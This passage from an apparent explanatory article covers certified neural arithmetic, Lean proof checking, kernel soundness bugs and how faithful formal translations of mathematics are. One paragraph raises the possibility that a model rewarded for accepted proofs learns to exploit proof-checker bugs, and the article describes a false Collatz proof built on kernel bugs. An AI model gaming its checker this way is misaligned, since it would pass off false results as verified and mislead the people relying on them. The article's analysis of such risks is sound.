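Graphics chips round differently, so a network that passes all the checks on one device might fail on another. Mohsenvand therefore records each view's margin, which is the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit of any other token, taking the smallest value if the view has several outputs. By Theorem 3, the correct token still has the highest logit if no logit changes by more than τ and the margin is greater than 2τ. In the worst case, the correct token's logit drops by τ and another token's rises by τ, which reduces the margin by 2τ and leaves it positive.

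On an Apple M4 laptop running the model in a web browser, the smallest margin was 3.02, for the column 5 + 6 with no carry. The outputs therefore stay correct as long as each logit changes by less than 1.51. On a server with more precise numbers, the smallest margin was 3.96. Compressing an earlier version of the model to 4-bit numbers caused much larger changes, turning some margins of +9.4 into −8.9.

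Checking all the views one at a time takes three and a half minutes on the laptop. During real calculations the software often processes several views at once, up to 32, which changes the rounding. Mohsenvand put every view into random batches and found that no logit moved by more than 1.09, safely below 1.51. But he tested only a sample of the possible batches and didn't prove a limit for all of them, so the guarantee for batched calculations is partly empirical.

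### Results and costs

Besides the 220 sums and products in the October 2026 comparison, Sketchpad solved all 200 problems in a separate test on the laptop. Mohsenvand had set these problems in advance, 50 of each type.

| Problem | Median time (s) | Slowest (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Division to 10 decimal places | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Square root to 6 decimal places | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Greatest common divisor, numbers up to 999 | 7.0 | 13.4 |
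| Sums and differences of up to 20 digits | 2.0 | 4.7 |

These perfect scores add little to what the certificate establishes about the network. They are more useful as evidence about the runtime, which the certificate doesn't cover.

A step takes about a tenth of a second, so 74,829 × 6,153 would take nearly six seconds if the steps ran one by one. An ordinary processor multiplies the two numbers in about a billionth of a second.

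To use the sheet in conversation, the model has to recognize when it needs an exact calculation and write it down correctly. Mohsenvand trained a second adapter for this, and the model calls the sheet much as other models call an interpreter. On new phrasings, the model used the sheet in 98.9% of the cases that needed it. It wrote the correct calculation for 92.8% of word problems. In the other 7% or so, the sheet accurately evaluated a calculation that didn't match the problem.

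The dialogue version also got worse at GSM8K's grade-school math problems. On 1,069 problems that Mohsenvand hadn't used during development, it scored 49.1%, 5.8 points below the original Qwen's 54.9%. It called the sheet on 619 of them and solved 327, while the original solved 368 of the same problems without a sheet. On the other 450, it solved 198 and the original solved 219. Because the loss appears in both groups, he attributes it to weaker multi-step reasoning and not to the sheet. An earlier check on 250 problems had shown a loss of only 1.6 points, but the margin of error was about twice that, and he had already compared four other versions on those problems.

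Mohsenvand's fourth theorem covers calculations that use the sheet several times. If every call is exact, a wrong final answer can come only from computing the wrong function, passing in the wrong numbers or combining the results wrongly, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these three errors. His algebra program, which solves equations and factors polynomials on the sheet, therefore checks its answers before returning them. For example, it tests an expansion by setting x = 1. This catches any single wrong coefficient but misses errors that cancel out. If the program expanded (x + 1)² as x² + 3x, the default check would accept it because both sides equal 4 at x = 1.

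### What the guarantee depends on

The trusted base includes the runtime, which is a few hundred lines of code for each procedure. The runtime doesn't write any digits of the result, but it determines where each number goes on the sheet and which three cells the model is given. If it shifted a partial product by one column, the final product could be wrong even if every step was right.

Mohsenvand proved his theorems in Lean, but the proofs assume that the runtime shows only views from the table and that the written procedures correctly compute products, quotients and so on. The runtime checks the first assumption at every step. The second requires trust in the long multiplication algorithm, which is easy to justify, and in this program's implementation of it, which is a little harder to justify.

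The guarantee also applies only to the device and software used to measure the margins. The certificate identifies the exact model files by their hashes. On a new graphics chip, the software by default rechecks only the tenth of the views with the smallest margins. This is quick and probably enough, but Theorem 1 requires checking all 2,446, so users who want the full guarantee have to request the full check.

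### Other networks with proofs

Sketchpad's closest predecessor is the network in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017), which carries out procedures by calling smaller procedures. They trained it to add one column of a sum and then call the addition procedure again for the rest. Each call resets the network's internal memory, so it can face only a finite number of different situations, all covered by 20,181 addition problems. After training on 200 worked examples with at most three digits, the network solved every one of these problems, which proved that it would add numbers of any length correctly. A version without the repeated calls also added 5,000-digit numbers correctly, but its memory carried over from column to column, so they couldn't prove that it always would.

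The proof for addition assumes that the two numbers have the same length and no leading zeros, though the researchers say both restrictions are easy to lift. To get a manageable set of cases for one sorting method, they had to show the network which of two numbers was larger instead of the numbers themselves. A single ten-element list then covered every case.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, found a prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 correctly applies all 1,857 rules of a very simple system that can, in principle, run any program. The model reads two symbols at a time and adds one or two to the end of a growing text. They checked that every output was correct but, unlike Mohsenvand, didn't record by what margin, so a small numerical difference on another machine might change an output.

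A network can also keep a memory between steps and still come with a proof, if the proof examines its weights. The recurrent networks of Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, add binary numbers one pair of bits at a time. Their whole memory h is a list of two to four numbers, which each step updates by

h′ = tanh(Ax + Bh + b),

where x is the pair of bits, A, B and b are weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Anselmi proves that the possible memories fall into separate regions with a gap between them, and that every update lands well inside the correct region. Small rounding errors therefore die out instead of building up, and the networks add numbers of any length correctly. Training on just 16 sums was enough to find such weights. Anselmi also had a second small network use the finished adder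 to multiply. He presents this as a route to a "Super AI", which is a lot to rest on binary arithmetic.

Papazov and colleagues proved less but had stronger test results. After training on sums of at most three digits, some of their controllers correctly added two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of 9s, which takes 50,070,010 correct steps in a row. They also extracted a table of states and rules from the trained networks and proved that the table works for every input. The proof covers the networks themselves only under the assumption that their memory never drifts too far from the states in the table, which the researchers tested but couldn't prove.

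Other proofs concern idealized training or hand-set weights. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) shows that a large enough group of simple networks will, with high probability, learn binary addition and multiplication exactly when their outputs are averaged and rounded to 0 or 1. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes only 40 training examples, but the proof is for infinitely wide networks, and longer numbers require new training. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) set a transformer's 280 parameters by hand so that it provably evaluates logical expressions of any depth.

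In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that set the weights of small networks, such as one that checks whether 16-digit card numbers are valid. They proved 12 of 15 networks exact on every input in a stated range. The 10¹⁶ possible card numbers are too many to test one by one, but the card-number network can reach only 145 relevant internal states, and checking those took a tenth of a second.

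They also handle rounding differently from Mohsenvand. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If a network's weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each sum total at most 2²⁴, no rounding occurs, whatever the order of addition. The guarantee then holds on any device that uses standard 32-bit arithmetic, and no margins need to be measured. It fails in the faster 16-bit modes, where one of the networks, which measures distances in a maze, goes wrong after 684 steps.

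The proofs can also show exactly where a network stops being correct. A network that finds shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted that on a chain of links, each of length 5, it would first fail at link 820, where the distance reaches 4,100, and it did. Beyond its limit the network returns 4,096, so they recommend treating that answer as a warning.

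Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that for a rule on its own, an ordinary program is simpler than a certified network. The same is true of Sketchpad, since the runtime could get the same results without the model by looking up the 2,446 answers in a table. The other reasons to use certified networks are much the same as those for built-in circuits, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that researchers can use a certified network as a test case because they already know its correct behaviour.

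## What does a proof checker establish?

Mohsenvand could certify Sketchpad because a single step has only 2,446 possible inputs. Most statements about infinitely many cases don't reduce to such a short list, so they need a proof, and language models are unreliable at writing proofs. The usual remedy is to have the model write its proof in Lean or a similar language, whose kernel then checks it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if models "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

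### A three-line proof

This Lean theorem states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and statement. `Prop` marks P and Q as statements, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The other two lines are tactics, small programs that build a proof step by step. `intro h` assumes P ∧ Q and names it h, which leaves Q ∧ P to prove. `exact` then supplies a proof made from the right half of h followed by the left half.

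The kernel doesn't rely on the tactics. It checks what they produce, an expression called a proof term, which here is `fun P Q h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`. Lean treats a statement as a type, much as programmers say that 5 has the type "whole number", and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. To check the proof, the kernel checks the types:

1. Since h has the type P ∧ Q, h.right has the type Q and h.left has the type P.
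2. A pair in angle brackets proves Q ∧ P only if its first part has the type Q and its second part has the type P, which is the case here.
3. The whole term therefore turns any proof of P ∧ Q into a proof of Q ∧ P, as the theorem requires.

If a model had written ⟨h.left, h.right⟩ instead, the first part would have type P where the rule requires Q, and Lean would reject the proof. A rejection shows only that this proof is invalid, and the theorem may still be true.

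Proofs of difficult theorems contain millions of such steps, but each one is just as mechanical, so checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If a model has ten plausible tactics at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, but checking any one takes only twenty steps.

Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power if the proof is long enough. In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), this took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile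 the code. He succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Acceptance as a training reward

ReTool's training compared each final answer with a known one, which requires an answer key and rewards correct answers even when the reasoning is wrong. A proof checker needs no answer key and checks every step, so its result is a very good reward for reinforcement learning.

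*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the list of current assumptions and goals, and a move is a tactic, which Lean either executes or rejects. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests promising tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search, similar to the one AlphaZero used for chess and Go, tries out the suggestions.

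Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several that must all be proved, only the longest of their proofs counts. If one step leaves two goals that take three and five further steps, the score is −6, not −9. This encourages the network to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million ordinary maths problems into some 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these and learned from the attempts that Lean verified. This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's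 AI chips running for 20 days.

Many of the translations presumably didn't match the original problems. Such errors would produce wrong answers in a solver pipeline, but they did little harm in training AlphaProof, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains after it is given the problem. A language model writes many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and the network trains on those before returning to the original. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with different amounts of computing per problem. The olympiad column covers past non-geometry problems, and the Putnam is an American undergraduate competition.

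| Method | Computing per problem | School competitions | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The best earlier system in the comparison solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. But AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computing in the last row of the table as in the first to raise its olympiad score by 25 points. With the most computing, it solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory but 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

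### Two olympiads

The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, had six problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Four of these asked for an answer, such as all the functions with some property, as well as a proof. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, after two to three days of training on each. One of the three was the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved.

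AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, using a language model to suggest extra points and lines and a symbolic engine to deduce what follows from them. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit, without a proof assistant or an expert to translate the questions. Finding proofs at this level evidently doesn't require a formal system. (Formal proofs may have played some part in training the two models, but the companies published few details.)

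Without a checker, someone has to read the proofs. That is manageable for five olympiad solutions but much harder for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and according to Buzzard, none of them had any Lean code.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that the non-trivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, and it limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper. Reading the code's 17 million lines at one line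 per second would take about 590 eight-hour days.

A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four things that they had established:

1. The formal statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
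2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several independent checkers in different programming languages.

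Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program could interfere with the check. The checkers avoided this risk by working from the exported file, which is plain data.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. It covered five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. A second kernel, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the five theorems. The proofs used only Lean's three standard axioms.

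On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. He did this without the usual sandbox, because his computers didn't allow it, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result with the sandbox.

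A kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true, and mathematicians will need longer to understand this proof than they did to verify it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language with the help of AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate claims but proved none of them outright, although the kernels had already accepted the whole proof.

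### Proofs about software

Programs are precise, so people can prove theorems about them too. This used to take experts years, and they did it only for a few critical programs. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to do it for 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the project, and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs.

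The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, a project that tests software by feeding it many semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Each test enters a library through a small program called an entry point. Claude worked on 239 of these and proved that, for any input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of a list) or failure of an assertion, a check that programmers wrote into the code. Testing could never establish this, since there are more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible inputs of just 64 bytes.

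The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. If a program sometimes crashes, no valid proof can show that it never does, so a proof attempt that gets stuck can point to the fault.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) stresses that the guarantees apply only to those entry points and inputs, and within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. If a real machine behaves differently from the model, the guarantees may fail. Because the proofs are about compiled code, one doesn't have to trust the compiler. But most laptops and phones use other processors, on which the same library runs as different machine code that the proofs don't cover.

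The property is also weak. A library that multiplied 74,829 by 6,153 and returned 460,422,737 would exit normally and meet the condition, although the answer is wrong. Proving that a library gives correct answers would require a formal description of the correct answers.

### What one still has to trust

No kernel can check whether a statement matches what its author meant. Even when the two match, an accepted proof depends on its axioms, the kernel and the software around it.

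Lean lets anyone add axioms, and the line `axiom shortcut : 1 = 2` would make every theorem provable. Lean's `#print axioms` command therefore lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics uses at most three, called `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. Any other axiom needs an explanation, and `sorryAx` means that the proof has a gap.

Some of the changes in this list are harmless. In an example from Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the same one-line proof uses two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, because the newer version fills in one step differently.

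Compiled evaluation adds to the trusted base. The kernel can do modest calculations itself, such as checking that 74,829 × 6,153 = 460,422,837. For long calculations, a user can instead have Lean compile a program, run it and accept the result without a step-by-step check. The proof then also depends on the compiler and on every library function the program calls. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2023) discussion, Lean users examined an example that called a random-number function in this way. Lean's logic assumes that a function always gives the same result for the same input, so a function that doesn't can lead to a contradiction.

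Errors outside the kernel can also make a false proof look genuine. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean 4.33.1 to show its usual check marks next to a very short, meaningless proof of the theorem. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, and the developers fixed it in the next version.

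### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is the part of a proof checker that people most need to trust, but it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that, starting from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a kernel bug. When one data type contained another, the kernel sometimes dropped parts of the definition before checking their types, so a badly formed expression could get through. That was enough to prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report on 28 July.

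Nanoda, an independent kernel, had also accepted the false proof. The week-old version that Kumar used had a different bug, and the proof was built to exploit both bugs. An up-to-date copy would have rejected it.

Researchers then found several more errors in the official kernel, some with the help of AI. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, Patrick Hulin had found one earlier in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. That error could do harm only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. Other errors also affected exported proofs, and the notes describe one false proof that nanoda accepted too.

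Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent proof checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he compares them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start when the first one breaks down. Lean has to store a complete proof term so that another program can recheck it, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson prefers an older design in which the programming language prevents anything outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the system doesn't have to store proofs. As of 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

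Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI that OpenAI had specialised in cybersecurity had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These bugs show that two separately written kernels often fail in different places, but because they came from a deliberate search, they don't show that a second checker has ever saved anyone from relying on a false theorem. Using both kernels protects well against accidental errors and less well against someone who studies both programs, as the Collatz proof demonstrated.

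An AI model might conceivably learn to exploit bugs in a proof checker, because training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward a false proof that the kernel accepted. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

### Checkers that come with proofs

In response to the bugs, Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a kernel that comes with its own proof. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory has no contradictions. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking procedure. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche is also fast, checking all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib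 in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, and so could the software con-leche runs on, including the library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. The same bug is unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers. Since October 2026, a single Lean command has been able to recheck a proof with all of these kernels.

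This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if the bug affected this proof.

No proof about the software can remove the assumption about set theory. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with an added axiom is consistent. The axiom asserts that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" infinite sizes, and standard set theory can't prove that even one exists. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on that work and shows that Lean's logic and the extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in the extended theory, and most would probably suspect a compiler error first.

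The size of AI-written proofs is a more immediate problem. De Moura says that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion, which the current method of exporting everything and rechecking it can't handle. His team is working on a more compact export format and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

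## How can one tell whether a formal statement says what was meant?

A kernel can accept a proof of a statement that nobody intended to make. Suppose a worked solution contains the step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 45", which is correct because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, changed the 45 to 51, which makes the step wrong, and gave it to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. The translation amounted to something like this:

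```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), but the x in the original step is about 1.46. No natural number satisfies the assumption, because the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so this theorem has a valid proof, and a version with 52 would have one too. When the step still had the correct 45, Kimina rightly made x a real number.

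Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction, because the translator turns a wrong step into a provable theorem. It would have done little harm in AlphaProof's training, which only needed a large supply of precise problems. But if someone formalizes a model's reasoning to catch its mistakes, silent correction hides those mistakes.

To measure the problem, one study took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that experts had marked as free of errors and used a language model to introduce a mistake into each one. A translator then formalized both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each result. If the translation of a faulty step can be proved, the translation is almost certainly wrong, so this check can detect bad translations without a person reading them.

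The four specialised translators in the test silently corrected many steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, also did this most on the harder problems. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, since the specialised models learn to produce statements that Lean can prove.

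A translator can score well on this test without being faithful. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every faulty one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

### Common translation errors

Impossible assumptions are only one way for a translation to go wrong. These are the usual ones:

- A translation can drop a hypothesis. One textbook theorem concerns a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses, and concludes that the set contains the identity matrix. The author had only invertible matrices in mind. In an example from Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, the Lean version leaves that out. Mathlib assigns an "inverse" to every matrix, and for a matrix that doesn't have one, it uses the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions,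 but it doesn't contain the identity.
- It can change the domain. A theorem in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook covers vector spaces over the real or the complex numbers. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, show a published Lean version that covers only the complex ones.
- It can weaken the conclusion. In an example from Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, a function should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification required the result to have the right length but not to belong to the collection. For a collection of [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].
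- It can make a condition empty, so that nothing meets it, as with 3ˣ = 5, or everything does. Zhang and colleagues found a translation with a condition about every loop in a region that never mentioned the loop again. All functions met it, and the theorem became false.

All of these translations are well formed. Anyone who tried to prove the matrix theorem would fail and might notice the mistake. A failed proof would not reveal the mistakes in the vector-space theorem and the list specification, because the theorem is true and a correct program meets the specification.

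### How often translations are wrong

Zhang and colleagues had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This verdict agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by Aristotle, another Lean system.

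The best of the eight systems was an agent built on GPT-5.2. It could compile its attempts and read the errors, search the library and the web, and get a first draft from a smaller model. Of its statements, 198 (87.2%) compiled, but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). Human reviewers checked the 67 that compiled but were rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then removed tools to see where the errors came from.

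| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Compiler feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Compiler feedback and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
| Compiler feedback, search and drafts | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Averaged over the possible combinations of the other tools, compiler feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points and the share that the judges accepted by 27.2. Nearly half of the additional statements that compiled therefore had the wrong meaning. An error message shows that a statement is malformed, and often the easiest repair is to state something else. Logic-LM's repairs had much the same effect on logical formulas. Taking many steps is a warning sign. In the versions with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24, although harder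 statements presumably also take longer.

Newer models do far better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model, compared with 20.7% from its own single attempts. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, review the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected, and had GPT-6.1 Sol check the review. The review attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors, 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to flaws in the textbook statements, and the remaining 7 to one or both of the last two causes.

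These results call for caution because Claude reviewed its own translations along with Astra's, and in a trial the review missed about one in six of the errors that people had found. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. Still, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to the translations in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, and reviewer error can't easily explain that inconsistency.

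One of the four real errors shows how subtle these errors have become. The theorem gives a formula for the number of different abelian groups of each size, where an abelian group is a set with a multiplication that obeys certain rules. Claude's translation compared the groups, but Lean used the set's standard multiplication each time instead of each group's own. All groups of a given size then counted as the same, so the formal statement implied that there is only one group of each size, although there are two of size four.

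The judge does poorly on strong models because they produce so few bad translations that most of its rejections are false alarms, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of a system's 1,000 translations are bad, the judge rejects 270 of those and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 of them and 99 good ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct.

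### When the context is missing

A sentence in a textbook often depends on definitions from many pages earlier. A theorem in Axler's textbook mentions a space V, but only an earlier passage says that its scalars may be real or complex. The ProofNet benchmark gave a complex-only version as the correct answer until experts revising the benchmark noticed the mistake.

Feng and colleagues tested whether models can find such errors when they have the relevant context. In 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, experts linked each phrase to the matching Lean code and marked each link as right or wrong. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, was 93.1% accurate at judging whether a whole formalization was faithful, averaged over faithful and unfaithful cases. But it found every error in only 34.3% of the faulty formalizations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more errors. Someone who corrects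 only the errors that Astra reports may well leave others in place.

In a second test, Feng and colleagues withheld the context for 146 pairs, which made 85 of them impossible to decide. Astra classified only 28.2% of these as undecidable. For the rest, it assumed one reading and gave a definite verdict. When given the context, it judged both possible readings correctly in 96.9% of cases, so it evidently could handle the mathematics but did not detect that context was missing.

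This fits with the good results of Astra and Claude on the 227 textbook statements, because a model can translate clear statements very well and still be poor at recognising unclear ones. Feng and colleagues tested judging rather than translating, but a translator that failed to recognise an unclear statement would presumably choose one reading without mentioning it.

The context may be hard to formalize. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions and other items from 103 graduate textbooks and traced which concepts each one depends on. The dependency chains are 30 concepts deep on average, and many of the concepts aren't in Mathlib. The best system correctly formalized 9.8% of theorems and similar statements, and 2.6% of the items with the deepest chains. They tested small specialized models and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, so the best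 current models surely do better, though they probably still find deep chains harder than shallow ones.

### Specifications for programs

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes correct outputs. Suppose a program searches a sorted list for a number and should return the first position where it occurs, counting from zero. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the answer is 1. A postcondition that only requires the number to be at the returned position would also accept 3, so a faulty program could pass. A precondition that requires each entry to be larger than the last would exclude this list, so a program could pass without handling repeated entries.

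Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, had models write specifications like this for 581 programming-contest problems in Verus, a tool that uses an SMT solver to check Rust programs. They then ran each specification on test cases, including inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. If the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, so many of its specifications failed only because they accepted invalid inputs or incorrect outputs.

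GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it couldn't specify. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it wrote a faulty specification. A model can also derive a specification from an existing program, but mistakes in the program tend to carry over. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs and examined the specifications that wrongly accepted them. More of these reflected the program's mistake than were too weak. On one set of problems, for example, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 of the first kind and 12 of the second.

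Copying the program is right, however, if the aim is to describe an existing system to look for bugs in it. Engineers often write such descriptions in TLA+, a language for stating which steps a system can take from each state. A checking tool then explores the possible sequences of steps. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) had models write TLA+ descriptions of eleven real systems, such as ZooKeeper, which keeps groups of servers coordinated. To test whether each description matched the code, they recorded the real system as it ran and checked whether the description allowed each recorded step.

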